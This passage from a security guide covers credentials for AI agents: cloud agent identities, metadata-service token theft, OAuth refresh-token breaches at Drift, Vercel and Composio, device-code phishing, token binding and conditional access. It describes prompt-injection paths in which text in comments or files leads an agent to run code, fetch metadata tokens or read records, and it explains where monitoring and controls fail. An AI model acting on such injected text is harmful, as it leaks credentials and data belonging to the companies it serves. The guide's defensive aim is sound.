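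| A copied token | Compass Security's test tokens were bearer tokens that lasted about ten minutes | The role's credentials work until they expire, unless a policy limits where | Rejected outside the agent's runtime by default |
| Outside services | Agent identity where the tool supports it; otherwise keys or a user's OAuth token | Signed tokens where the service accepts federation; otherwise the vault | OAuth client credentials, API keys or passwords from a credential store |

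Google's default is the strongest of the three against a stolen token, but a developer who deploys on Agent Runtime has to choose the agent identity. The developer can also switch off the token protection, though Google strongly discourages this. Microsoft's design is more useful to a company that wants to manage many agents from one directory, including some on other platforms. Its guide for those platforms covers AWS and the automation tool n8n, but Microsoft removed Google Cloud from it in May 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026).

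### Any code on the host can use the identity

The metadata service doesn't restrict tokens to the programs on the machine that should have them. Microsoft describes the endpoint as open to any client application on the virtual machine that can make web requests. AWS's *Runtime security best practices* likewise warns that any code or person inside an AgentCore agent's virtual machine can obtain the execution role's credentials.

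This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because many agents write and run code. An intruder has to break into a normal server before running a program on it, but a sentence in a customer comment may lead an agent to run one. That program can then request fresh tokens from the platform just as the agent does, so storing no secret doesn't prevent the attack.

The endpoint can also leak tokens without any foreign code on the machine, as in the earlier case of a malicious MCP server that supplies an internal address. A tool that fetches web pages creates the same risk. If text in a file leads the agent to fetch the metadata service's address, the reply may contain a token, which then enters the model's conversation and may reach an attacker. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request that the outsider couldn't make directly.

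The cloud providers make this harder. Azure's documentation shows a special header in each request to the endpoint, which a tool that accepts only an address usually can't add. The second version of AWS's metadata service for agents requires a session token, which the caller must first obtain with a different kind of request. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* rates the older version a medium-level risk and recommends requiring the newer one.

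Both protections assume a crude tool. An agent that can run its own code can send any header and any kind of request, so neither will stop it. The company then has to keep the code away from the endpoint:

- Run code that the model writes in a sandbox with no identity and no network route to the metadata service.
- Give the sandbox only the data it needs, and let the program outside it make the authenticated calls.
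- Block the metadata address in every tool that fetches web pages, including after redirects.
- Keep the identity's permissions small, since the other measures may fail.

Google's certificate-bound tokens are valid only in the agent's own runtime, so a token that leaks into a conversation can't be used elsewhere. They don't stop code inside that runtime from using the token to call the database.

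### Shared identities and broad roles

Developers often share one identity among agents because it saves setting up permissions again. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for creating agents, all unpublished agents in a project use the same identity. Microsoft tells customers to treat this shared identity as "a broader blast radius". Publishing an agent gives it its own identity.

If ten agents share an identity and each needs three permissions that no other agent needs, the identity must hold 30, and every agent has 27 more than its task requires. As with a shared key, the company can't tell from the log which agent acted, and it can't cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

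The shared identity's roles don't carry over when an agent is published, so an administrator has to assign them again. It is better to copy only the roles that the agent used, though a broad role is very tempting when a published agent suddenly fails on every call.

Google similarly lets an administrator give a role to every agent in a project or organisation with one command. Google suggests doing this for common needs, such as logging and access to models, but granting access to data agent by agent. This division seems sensible.

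None of these methods limits what the identity may do. The intruder who deleted Azure storage accounts used roles that administrators had assigned, and a managed identity with the same roles would have allowed the same deletions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 API permissions to agent identities, and Entra blocked only 97. It blocked one permission to change all applications in a directory but allowed a closely related one that also lets its holder add credentials to them. Entra also allowed the Azure Owner role, which gives full control over the resources it covers.

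Entra's blocks still help prevent the worst mistakes, such as making an agent a global administrator. But about 91% of the tested permissions are available, so the administrator decides how much an agent can do. AWS likewise advises against giving production agents the policies that its command-line tool generates, because they are too broad.

Permissions can also outlast the agent. In Google Cloud, a deleted agent's grants stay in the company's policies until someone removes them. They are inactive, since a replacement gets a new identity even if it has the same name and code, but they make it harder for a reviewer to see who has access.

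### Services that don't accept these identities

Federation needs a vendor that lets its customers create trust records. The prerequisites in AWS's *Getting started with outbound identity federation* include an account at the outside service that can create these records. For example, C1, which manages access rights for companies, lets a customer register its AWS account as an issuer, with the customer's own C1 domain as the audience. Many other vendors offer only an API key.

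Cloud providers allow for tools that need a stored secret. Google's documentation lists API keys and passwords among the ways to authenticate to outside tools, though it advises against passwords. In Foundry, agent identities work only for connections between agents and with MCP servers that support them, and other tools may need keys. These services need either the vaults and brokers described earlier or an OAuth client secret, which also has to be stored.

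The software also has to run on a platform that can attest to its identity. Many developers run agents on their own laptops, under their own accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that these agents are hard to register centrally and that running them this way encourages people to keep static credentials in local files. SPIFFE can identify software on a company's own servers, but a laptop agent that uses its owner's account looks like its owner to every service it calls.

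### The scheduled assistant with fewer keys

The scheduled assistant now connects to three services and a language model, using a static key for each. Suppose the company hosts the assistant in its own cloud, the database accepts tokens from the company's identity provider as well as keys, the drive's vendor accepts federation, and the chat service issues only its own long-lived tokens.

| Connection | Can it drop its key? | What the assistant uses |
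|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Yes | Its managed or agent identity, with read access to the customer table |
| Shared drive | Yes | A signed token from the company's cloud, which the vendor exchanges for a token limited to one folder |
| Chat service | No | The existing token, in a broker that allows posts to one channel |
| Language model | Yes, if the company reaches the model through its own cloud; no, if an outside provider accepts only API keys | The same identity as for the database, or a key with a spending limit in the broker |

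The company has to check each assumption with the vendor. For example, if the drive's vendor supports OAuth but not federation, the assistant needs a client secret for the drive, and that connection belongs in the same row as the chat service. The database is the most valuable of the four, so it is the one to move first.

The chat token moves to the broker, and the assistant authenticates to the broker with its managed identity. This leaves no static key on the machine where the model reads customer comments.

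An intruder who gains control of the assistant's program could still query the database, read the folder and post to the channel for as long as the intrusion lasts, but couldn't steal a key and use it three months later. To end the intruder's access, the company can shut down the machine, remove the identity's roles and wait for the last tokens to expire. With a static key, it would have to find and replace every copy.

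The move away from stored keys isn't finished until someone revokes the developer's original database key. Some services also let an administrator turn off keys altogether, which prevents developers from creating new ones.

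## What happens when an OAuth token is stolen

The on-request assistant reads the shared drive in the employee's name, so it still depends on OAuth. When she approved the connection, the drive's authorization server may have issued a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens for weeks or months. Anyone who copies the refresh token may be able to do the same.

Refresh tokens weaken the usual advice to replace keys with OAuth. The earlier comparison, in which a 90-day key stayed exposed 2,160 times as long as a 60-minute token, covered only access tokens. According to Huntress, a Microsoft 365 refresh token can be valid for up to 90 days. A thief may be able to keep using it even after the user resets her password, because the token comes from the grant she approved, and the authorization server decides whether a new password ends that grant.

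OAuth ties each refresh token to one client. An application that runs on a server normally has to authenticate when it uses the token, often with a client secret, so a copied refresh token is useless alone. Users of a desktop application can extract any client secret stored in it, so a thief may need only the refresh token. Hosted products often store their client secret and their customers' refresh tokens in the same environment, so one break-in can expose both.

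### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, a maker of sales software, and connects to other systems such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for many companies.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the break-in from an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm:

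1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded the contents of several code repositories.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. With those tokens, the intruder read customers' data through the connections.

These statements leave out how the intruder moved from GitHub to AWS. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either one. Mandiant reported in its closing summary that the intruder used GitHub personal access tokens, which are static keys, and copied secrets from environment variables. One of those secrets may have given the intruder access to the AWS environment, but neither Salesloft nor Mandiant confirms this.

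From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder exported support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities from customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder mainly wanted to collect more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, so a customer who had pasted a key into a support case could lose that key too.

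Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Salesloft at first said the theft affected only customers who had connected Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August, and then revoked those tokens. The intruder had used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, but the tokens' limits prevented access to other accounts at the same companies.

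The figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google's threat team, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Google's own advisory gives no count. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) later made the stronger claim that the attackers had compromised applications at more than 700 organisations.

The intruder tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce system of Okta, an identity software company that used Drift. The attempt failed and Okta lost no data because it had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025).

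### Vercel and Composio, 2026

The breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications, began with a Context AI product that Vercel had not bought. The product was a consumer workspace in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. A Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026).

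In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its AWS environment and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into Vercel's internal systems.

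The attacker then read customers' environment variables that weren't marked as sensitive. Vercel had stored these in a form it could convert back to readable text, and they could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel told customers to replace these keys and passwords before deleting any project, because a key to another company's service still works after the project is deleted. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after its first bulletin.

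Composio connects AI agents to other applications and stores the credentials, much like the brokers described earlier. An attacker broke in without needing an employee's approval. Composio (2026) reports that the attacker first got into an internal agent that monitored its systems, used that agent to reach the tools that repair broken connectors, and ended up running code in the sandbox where Composio carries out tool calls.

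Composio lists 5,001 exposed connections to GitHub and 41 to other services, together about 0.3% of its active connections. One of the exposed GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. A cache that the attacker could probably read also held 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio.

A few of the stolen tokens did harm well beyond the service that issued them. The attacker had Gmail tokens belonging to some Composio employees, and some of Composio's internal systems let people sign in through an emailed link. The attacker could therefore use a token that allowed reading mail to get into those systems. A reviewer assessing a mail-reading scope should consider every account that someone could sign in to through the mailbox.

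Composio has since changed how it stores credentials and lists hashed keys among the changes. A hash lets Composio check a customer's key without keeping a readable copy. It can't store GitHub tokens only as hashes, because it has to send the original token to GitHub on every call.

### EvilTokens and the approved sign-in

EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, emerged in February 2026. The EvilTokens campaign exploited a sign-in method for devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions and printers, and did not involve breaking into a vendor. Normally the device shows a short code, which its owner enters on Microsoft's website before signing in there. The device then receives an access token and a refresh token.

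In this campaign the waiting "device" was the attacker's software. Emails disguised as construction bids or documents to sign led people to a page with a code and a button linking to Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. Victims entered their own passwords and passed the multi-factor checks, and Entra then issued valid tokens to the attacker.

Huntress first reported the campaign on 20 March, with victims at more than 340 organisations that use Microsoft 365. The first case was on 19 February, 29 days before the report, and the surge began on 2 March, so accounts that spread the victims over five weeks give too long a period. In a podcast from Microsoft Threat Intelligence (2026), Jamie Levy of Huntress put the number at 344 organisations "all within 16 days", which fits if she was counting from the surge.

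The number covers only Huntress's customers. Huntress believes the total could run into the thousands, and Arctic Wolf, another security firm, also saw hundreds of affected organisations. The number is a count of captured accounts, not of data thefts. Huntress says it prevented later misuse in all of its cases, according to CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations*.

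### Short lifetimes and refresh token rotation

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but it does little if the thief also has the refresh token and any client credential needed to use it. Both the Drift intruder and the EvilTokens customers had refresh tokens. The authorization server can limit the refresh token's lifetime too, for example by expiring it after two weeks without use or 90 days in total. The employee then has to approve access again every few months.

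The scheduled assistant can avoid the problem, because with a managed identity it has no need of a refresh token.

For connections that need one, the server can replace the refresh token each time the client uses it and watch for the old one. This is refresh token rotation with reuse detection:

1. The assistant presents refresh token A. The server returns a new access token and refresh token B, and stops accepting A.
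2. Suppose a thief had already copied A. If the thief presents it now, the server sees a token that someone has used before.
3. The server can't tell which caller is the thief, so it cancels the whole series, including B.
4. The employee has to approve the connection again, and the thief's copy is worthless.

The method also works if the thief uses A first. The thief gets B, and the assistant's next attempt to use A reveals the theft. How soon that happens depends on how often the assistant refreshes. If it refreshes every hour and access tokens last an hour, the thief has at most about two hours, one until the assistant's next attempt and one more on the last access token. If the employee uses the assistant only on Mondays, the thief could have a week.

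Token theft from an abandoned connection triggers no alarm, because only the thief presents the token. Token Security's finding about unused chatbots with live credentials suggests that this could be common. Rotation also doesn't stop an intruder who can keep reading the vendor's token store, because they can copy each new token as it arrives.

False alarms also happen. If the network drops the reply that contains B, the assistant will try A again and lose its connection. To avoid this, some servers accept the old token for a few more seconds or minutes, but a thief can use it during that time too. Copies of one agent that share a refresh token will also cause false alarms.

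RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, requires authorization servers to either rotate refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret or bind those tokens to the client.

### Binding a token to a key

One way to bind a token is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the method that NIST's post points to, which the IETF published as RFC 9449. The client creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one:

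1. When the assistant asks for a token, it sends the public key and a short statement signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the access token.
3. For each call, the assistant signs a new statement with the method and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The drive checks the signature, and checks that the public key matches the hash in the token.

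The last check is an equation:

hash stored in the token = BASE64URL(SHA-256(public key sent with the call))

A thief who copies both the token and one signed statement can at most repeat that same request for a short time. The drive can prevent this by rejecting identifiers it has already received, or by requiring a value it has just supplied.

Mutual TLS, defined in RFC 8705, does the same job within the encrypted connection itself. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate when a connection opens, but with mutual TLS the client does too. The authorization server writes a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the drive accepts the token only over a connection in which the client uses that certificate. Google's certificate-bound tokens for agents, described earlier, follow the same idea.

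Mutual TLS saves the assistant from signing every request, but every client needs a certificate. It can also fail when a gateway in front of the service ends the encrypted connection without passing on the client's certificate. DPoP works through such gateways, which makes it easier to add to an existing API.

Okta argues that DPoP prevents the replay of stolen tokens, which it calls the central issue in the Drift theft. Okta sells products that support DPoP, and a network limit protected Okta itself in that theft. Its argument holds for a thief who has only the tokens, but the Drift intruder was inside the environment where Drift kept them. If the private keys that DPoP relies on had been there as files, the intruder could have taken those too. Vendors can keep the keys in hardware or in a key service that signs statements but never releases the keys. An intruder could then use the keys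 only while still inside the vendor's environment.

DPoP leaves a gap for applications that run on servers. RFC 9449 doesn't bind their refresh tokens to the DPoP key, because client authentication already protects them. But if the client authenticates with a secret, a thief who has both the secret and the refresh token can request a new access token and bind it to their own key. A vendor that adopts DPoP should therefore also replace its client secret with a certificate or signing key.

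EvilTokens defeats both methods. The attacker's software requested the tokens, so any key bound to them would be the attacker's.

The service also has to support the binding. The company can ask its drive vendor for DPoP, but it can't add the check itself.

### Network limits

Okta's restriction worked with ordinary bearer tokens and required no change to Drift's software. Okta could set it up because Salesforce lets customers restrict API access by IP address and Drift had published the addresses its calls came from. The same controls protected Okta from another theft of Salesforce tokens that began in late October 2025, through Gainsight, a maker of customer management software.

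The restriction is uncommon because it takes work to set up. CyberScoop describes the process as manual and often laborious, and every vendor involved has to help. Okta adds that many services don't offer the setting. Okta's account carries some weight because the control that protected it was a Salesforce feature, not one of its own products.

IP addresses also change. After its breach, Composio limited existing API keys to the addresses each customer had used in the previous two weeks. Valid keys then stopped working for customers who were on a VPN or whose address had changed. An agent in a shared cloud may have no fixed address to list.

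A network limit doesn't block an intruder who makes calls from inside the vendor's systems. If the Drift intruder had made the calls from Drift's own servers, Okta's rule would have let them through. If a company allows a cloud provider's whole address range, its rule also lets through calls from every other customer of that provider.

### Revocation

Revoking a refresh token may not invalidate access tokens already issued, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry, without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. Some identity providers can also cut off live sessions as part of conditional access.

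In these incidents, OAuth tokens were easier to revoke than API keys. Salesloft replaced Drift's central client keys, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke it themselves at each outside service. Composio revoked what it could across about 100 applications, but couldn't revoke most API keys. It asked more than 50 providers for help with the rest.

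Composio also can't revoke some OAuth tokens. It estimates that this affects less than 5% of its connections. For example, Google refuses a vendor's request to revoke a token if the customer's administrator approved the application for the whole company, so the administrator has to remove the application.

Deleting a connection in a vendor's settings doesn't necessarily revoke the token, which Composio warns may still be valid at the other service. Employees probably assume that deleting it is enough, and an accurate inventory of grants is the only way to find the ones they left behind.

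Revoking a stolen token helps more the sooner someone notices the theft. At Klue, a software company, an intruder collected Salesforce access and refresh tokens on 11 June 2026. Salesforce raised the alarm the next day and Klue responded that morning, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*. At Drift, the stolen tokens worked for at least 12 days. In both cases the intruder could export data before anyone acted. Revocation can't recover the exported data, so the company also has to replace every secret in it.

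The company should also look for anything the thief added. Microsoft describes a group, Storm-2945, that used device code phishing to register devices in victims' Entra directories. Revoking the stolen tokens may not remove these devices. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* advises companies to restrict device code sign-in wherever they don't need it. Some command-line tools use that method, so a few developers may need an exception.

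### NIST's draft guidance

In December 2025, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an initial public draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (IR 8587), which advises US federal agencies and their cloud providers on token theft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. The draft is not binding, and NIST often revises drafts after comments, so a reviewer who sees IR 8587 cited in a vendor's paperwork should ask which version the vendor means.

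The draft also covers token forgery, which none of the remedies above prevents. An attacker who steals an authorization server's signing key can create tokens for any user and bind them to a key the attacker chooses. Only the provider can protect the signing key. The draft therefore divides responsibility between providers and agencies, and recommends that cloud providers let agencies see and configure their token controls. Okta was asking for the same kind of control when it complained about missing address restrictions.

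### Which remedies would have helped

The table applies each remedy to the four incidents. The entries are judgments about what would probably have happened, except the one for Okta's network limit, which did stop the Drift tokens. The last row covers rules on what employees may approve, because the Vercel and EvilTokens cases both began with an employee's approval.

| Remedy | Drift | Vercel | Composio | EvilTokens |
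|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access tokens | No change; the intruder had refresh tokens | Little change if the attacker had a refresh token | Shortens the theft only where no refresh token leaked | No change; the attacker had a refresh token |
| Refresh token rotation with reuse detection | May shorten it, for connections in regular use | May shorten it, but only while Context AI's product was still running | May shorten it, for connections in regular use | No change; only the attacker had the token |
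| DPoP or mutual TLS | Stops it if the private keys were out of reach | Stops it if the private keys were out of reach | Stops later use elsewhere, but not calls from inside Composio | No change; the token would be bound to the attacker's key |
| Network limits | Stops it, for customers who set them | Stops it if Google accepted the token only from Context AI's addresses | Stops use from outside, but not calls from inside Composio | Stops it if the company accepts only its own network |
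| Faster revocation | Shortens it | Shortens it, but the attacker may already have moved to other accounts | Shortens it, except for most API keys | Shortens it |
| Limits on what employees may approve | No change; customers wanted the connection | Probably stops it | Little change; customers wanted the connections | Stops it if the company blocks device code sign-in |

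## Conditional access and device compliance

The EvilTokens victims had passed Entra's password and multi-factor checks, but an identity provider can require more before it issues a token. Its conditional access rules can depend on the caller, the service, the device, the location and the estimated risk. Microsoft Entra is a useful example because it has separate rules for agents.

### How the identity provider decides

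Suppose an employee asks the on-request assistant for the weekly summary, and the customer database accepts Entra tokens. Microsoft describes its policies as if-then statements that Entra evaluates before it issues a token. For the database, the decision goes like this:

1. The assistant asks Entra for a token with the employee as its subject and the database as its audience.
2. Entra gathers signals about the request, such as her groups, the device she signed in from, its location, and any sign that someone else is using her account.
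3. Entra finds every policy whose subject, audience and conditions match the request.
4. Entra checks what each matching policy demands. A policy can block the request, or it can require something, such as multi-factor authentication or a compliant device.
5. If the request meets all the demands, Entra issues the token. If a policy blocks it, Entra refuses. If the employee could still meet a demand, the assistant has to send her back to sign in and then ask again.

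One policy that blocks a request overrides any number that would allow it. But a request that matches no policy gets its token without any extra check. Access is blocked by default only if the company has written a policy to block everything it hasn't approved. In early June 2026, Microsoft's text still said that access to a resource outside the policy "is blocked by default", but that sentence was gone by mid-June.

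Conditional access determines whether the assistant gets a token but doesn't affect the token's scopes. If the assistant's grant lets it delete customer records, it can still do so with a token issued after five successful checks.

### When the identity provider decides again

Entra applies the policies each time it issues or refreshes an access token. In between, most services check only the token itself. If the company dismisses the employee just after the assistant has received a one-hour token, the assistant may still be able to read the database in her name for almost an hour.

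Continuous access evaluation shortens this delay. A service that supports it receives certain events from Entra and can refuse a token that hasn't expired. Microsoft lists five events:

- an administrator deletes or disables the user's account;
- the user's password changes;
- someone turns on multi-factor authentication for the user;
- an administrator revokes a token;
- Entra detects a higher risk that someone has taken over the account.

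If an administrator revokes the employee's tokens, Entra notifies the service. The next time the assistant presents its token, the service rejects it and directs the assistant to get a new one from Entra. Entra then applies the policies again and prompts the employee to sign in.

The application has to handle that refusal, and some don't. According to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, Outlook and Teams handle it on every platform, but Office in the browser does not. Events can also take longer than the intended few minutes to reach the service.

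According to Microsoft, applications that support the method can receive tokens that last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour. Graslie argues that the longer-lived token is safer because the service can refuse it as soon as something happens, while a short-lived token works until it expires. Office 365 IT Pros, in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), is less convinced that longer lifetimes are an improvement.

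Who is right depends on what the thief has. If the thief copied only an access token, a one-hour token works for another 30 minutes on average and a 28-hour token for another 14 hours. The long token is safer only if someone notices the theft and revokes the token within about half an hour. If the thief also has a refresh token, as in the Drift and EvilTokens cases, the short token loses that advantage, and continuous access evaluation is better because revocation also stops the access token already in use.

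Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a test in which Fabian Bader compared the two kinds of token on Microsoft Graph in 15 scenarios. Some ordinary tokens also stopped working before they expired, for example after an administrator deleted or disabled the account. Bader ran only one series of measurements, so his timings are rough.

A change in the device is not among the five events. If the employee's laptop stops being compliant at noon, Entra will probably not take that into account until the assistant next refreshes its token. In Microsoft's example, its software libraries refresh a 24-hour Microsoft Graph token after 12 hours. A longer-lived token can therefore mean a longer wait before a device rule takes effect.

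The list also fits the scheduled assistant poorly, because an agent identity has no password or multi-factor authentication. The short life of its tokens, about ten minutes in Compass Security's tests, matters more than the list. A company can measure how quickly it can stop the assistant by disabling a test agent and timing how long the agent's last token still works at the database.

### How a device is found compliant

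Entra relies on Intune, Microsoft's device management system, to say whether a laptop is compliant. The finding reaches Entra in a few steps:

1. The company enrols the laptop in Intune, and the laptop gets its own identity in Entra, with a private key that stays on the machine.
2. An administrator writes the rules. They might require disk encryption, a recent version of the operating system and working antivirus software.
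3. The laptop reports its settings each time it checks in with Intune, which compares them with the rules.
4. Intune records the result in the laptop's entry in Entra.
5. When the employee signs in, the laptop uses its key to prove which device it is. Entra looks up the entry and applies any policy that requires a compliant device.

At sign-in, Entra uses the compliance status from the laptop's last check-in and doesn't inspect the laptop itself, so the status may be out of date. The administrator's rules determine how strict the compliance check is. By default, Intune treats an enrolled device with no compliance policy as compliant, so an administrator should change that setting before relying on the status.

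Other device signals are much weaker. A policy can consider which operating system the device appears to run. However, Entra Diff's *Conditional Access*, part of a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a new warning that Microsoft doesn't verify this information and that callers can change it. For example, a program on a server can identify itself as a phone.

Compliance describes the machine's settings. It doesn't tell Entra which program on the machine is asking for the token, or why.

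### Rules for each kind of token

The subject of the token determines which policies Entra considers, so the three access patterns have different rules:

| | Delegated access | Agent identity | Agent's own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the policy covers | Users and groups | Agent identities, chosen singly, by blueprint or by label | Agents' user accounts, all together, chosen singly or by label |
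| Conditions | Risk, location and device of the user | Agent risk (preview) | Agent risk, where the agent runs, device type and network (preview) |
| Possible results | Block, or require a further check from the user | Block | Block, or require a compliant device or network |
| Can a device rule help? | Yes, it checks the user's device | No, the agent has no device to check | Yes, if the agent runs on a managed machine |

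For the on-request assistant, the employee's laptop has to be compliant, but the server that runs the assistant doesn't. According to Microsoft's June text, a network rule in this pattern likewise refers to where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. If the policy allows sign-ins only from the company's office, an assistant running on a vendor's server abroad will pass as long as the employee is in the office.

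The scheduled assistant uses an agent identity, so blocking is the only control Entra offers. No person is present to complete a further check. A device rule wouldn't help, because an agent that runs directly in the cloud has no device. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* notes that such a rule would block the agent with no way to resolve the block.

Microsoft's rules for agents' own user accounts changed during 2026. In January, *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, listed device compliance and location among the controls that didn't apply to agents. By mid-June, Microsoft's documentation described both as available in preview for agents' user accounts. Microsoft's workshop guide, *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, still describes blocking as the only control for every kind of agent,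 so reviewers may find either version.

The new device rule works only for agents that operate a desktop. According to Microsoft, the only kind of machine that could be enrolled for this in June was the Windows 365 Cloud PC for Agents, a Windows desktop that Microsoft hosts and Intune manages. The network rule also requires Microsoft's Global Secure Access software on that desktop. Either policy will block every agent account that runs directly in the cloud unless an administrator limits it to agents that run on these desktops.

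When an agent runs on a managed desktop, the device compliance rule protects against a thief who uses the agent's credentials from another machine, but not against a prompt injection in a file that the agent opens on its own compliant desktop.

Giving the scheduled assistant a user account only to make device rules available would be a mistake. Microsoft advises creating these accounts only when an agent has to act as a user or reach something restricted to user accounts. An account with a mailbox and a place in group chats would give the assistant more access than the Monday summary needs.

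### What the rules for agents cost

The licence terms also depend on the pattern. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) explains that Entra checks delegated access against the user's own token. The user therefore needs a Microsoft 365 licence, E3 for conditional access and E5 for risk-based protection. A company whose employees already have E3 can apply device rules to the on-request assistant without buying anything for the agent.

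Policies for agent identities now need an additional product. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation said that it would soon enforce a licence for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* shows that Microsoft then replaced "Starting soon" with a plain requirement, and Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026) records two ways to meet it as of 7 August. By late November, Microsoft's guide for autonomous agents listed these options:

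- Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365;
- Agent 365 together with Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3;
- Agent 365 together with Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5, if the policy uses agent risk.

Companies already using these policies also have to check their licences. According to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*, customers without Agent 365 or E7 will need the right licence to keep the features.

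### What agent risk can detect

Agent risk is the only condition that a policy for agent identities can use. Entra builds a picture of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists these reasons for flagging an agent:

- It tried to reach resources it doesn't usually use.
- It signed in far more often than usual.
- It tried and failed to reach resources for which it has no permission.
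- It signed in on behalf of a user whose account is itself at risk.
- Its activity matched a known attack pattern.
- An administrator confirmed that someone had compromised it.

The scheduled assistant should be easy to monitor because it does the same few things every Monday. If someone stole its credentials and signed in repeatedly within minutes, as the ConnectWise intruders did, the change would be obvious.

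As of May 2026, however, all of these detections were "offline", meaning Entra made them after the sign-in. A policy that blocks risky agents therefore can't stop the sign-in that first triggers a detection, although it can stop later ones. An intruder who works as fast as the ARTEX agents could have taken the data by then.

Agent risk is also a poor defence against prompt injection. If a customer comment leads the assistant to post the wrong details in its usual channel, nothing in its sign-ins looks unfamiliar, because it signs in at the usual time and uses the usual services.

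The condition is more useful once someone knows about an attack. When an administrator marks an agent as compromised, its risk becomes high and every policy that blocks high-risk agents applies to it. Disabling the agent is broader, since it prevents all its sign-ins across Entra and connected applications. Microsoft also points out that risk detection and risk policies depend on each other, because a company with only detection will see the risk without blocking anything.

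### An agent on an employee's laptop

Suppose an employee installs an agent on her work laptop to help with spreadsheets. The agent runs under her account, using either her signed-in browser or the tokens stored by her command-line tools. She asks it to collect some figures from the customer database.

Each check in the company's policy succeeds. The user is an employee, she passed multi-factor authentication that morning, the laptop is compliant, and she is in the office. Entra issues a token in her name, and the database log shows her reading customer records. The log would look the same if the agent read those records because it followed an injected instruction in a file on the shared drive.

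Conditional access can't distinguish the agent from the user because the policy treats the agent as part of her. Binding tokens to her laptop doesn't help, since the agent is on the same laptop. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo object that an agent with local account access can impersonate the user, and that the company then can't reliably hold anyone accountable for what happened.

They suggest running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, or within a hardened harness, the software around the model that limits what it can do. They also want each agent to have its own identity and credentials. These remedies solve different parts of the problem:

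| Arrangement | What the agent can reach on the laptop | Whose name the database sees | Does a device rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own account | Everything she can reach | Hers | Yes |
| A sandbox on the laptop | The files and tools that she puts inside | Hers, if she gives the agent her token | Yes, if she signed in outside the sandbox |
| A separate local account on the laptop | The files of that account | Hers, if she signs in there | Probably, because it is the same laptop |
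| The agent's own user account on a managed Cloud PC | Nothing | The agent's | Yes |

The sandbox is worth having because it can keep an injected command away from the user's other files and stored tokens. But once the user puts their own database token inside, the database again identifies the program as the user. A separate local account has the same weakness, although the laptop's log will at least record which account ran the program.

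The database can distinguish an agent from its user only if the agent has its own identity. In Microsoft's design, that means moving the agent to a hosted desktop or to the company's cloud, which many developers won't want. For agents that stay on laptops, device management can do more than conditional access because it can control which programs run there.

Another option is to require a fresh sign-in for the most sensitive services, so that the agent can't use a session from earlier in the day. This works if the employee reads the prompt, but an agent that asks for approval all day trains them to click "allow" without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying too heavily on these prompts and compare the problem to attacks that send repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one.

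### Requests that the policies miss

Conditional access protects only services that accept tokens from the identity provider. An agent that uses an API key never asks Entra for anything, so no policy applies to it. For the on-request assistant's three services, the coverage is uneven:

- The database accepts Entra tokens, so Entra applies the policies every time the assistant gets or refreshes one.
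- The drive's vendor runs its own authorization server. Entra applies the policies if the employee signs in through it to approve the connection, but the assistant can later refresh its drive token without returning to Entra. If her laptop stops being compliant, the assistant keeps reading her files. Enterprise-managed authorization would help, because the vendor would then rely on new grants from Entra.
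- The chat service issues its own long-lived tokens, and no policy covers them.

A service must also have an entry in the company's directory before a policy can name it. If the company builds its own MCP server for the database, a developer has to register the server as an application in Entra.

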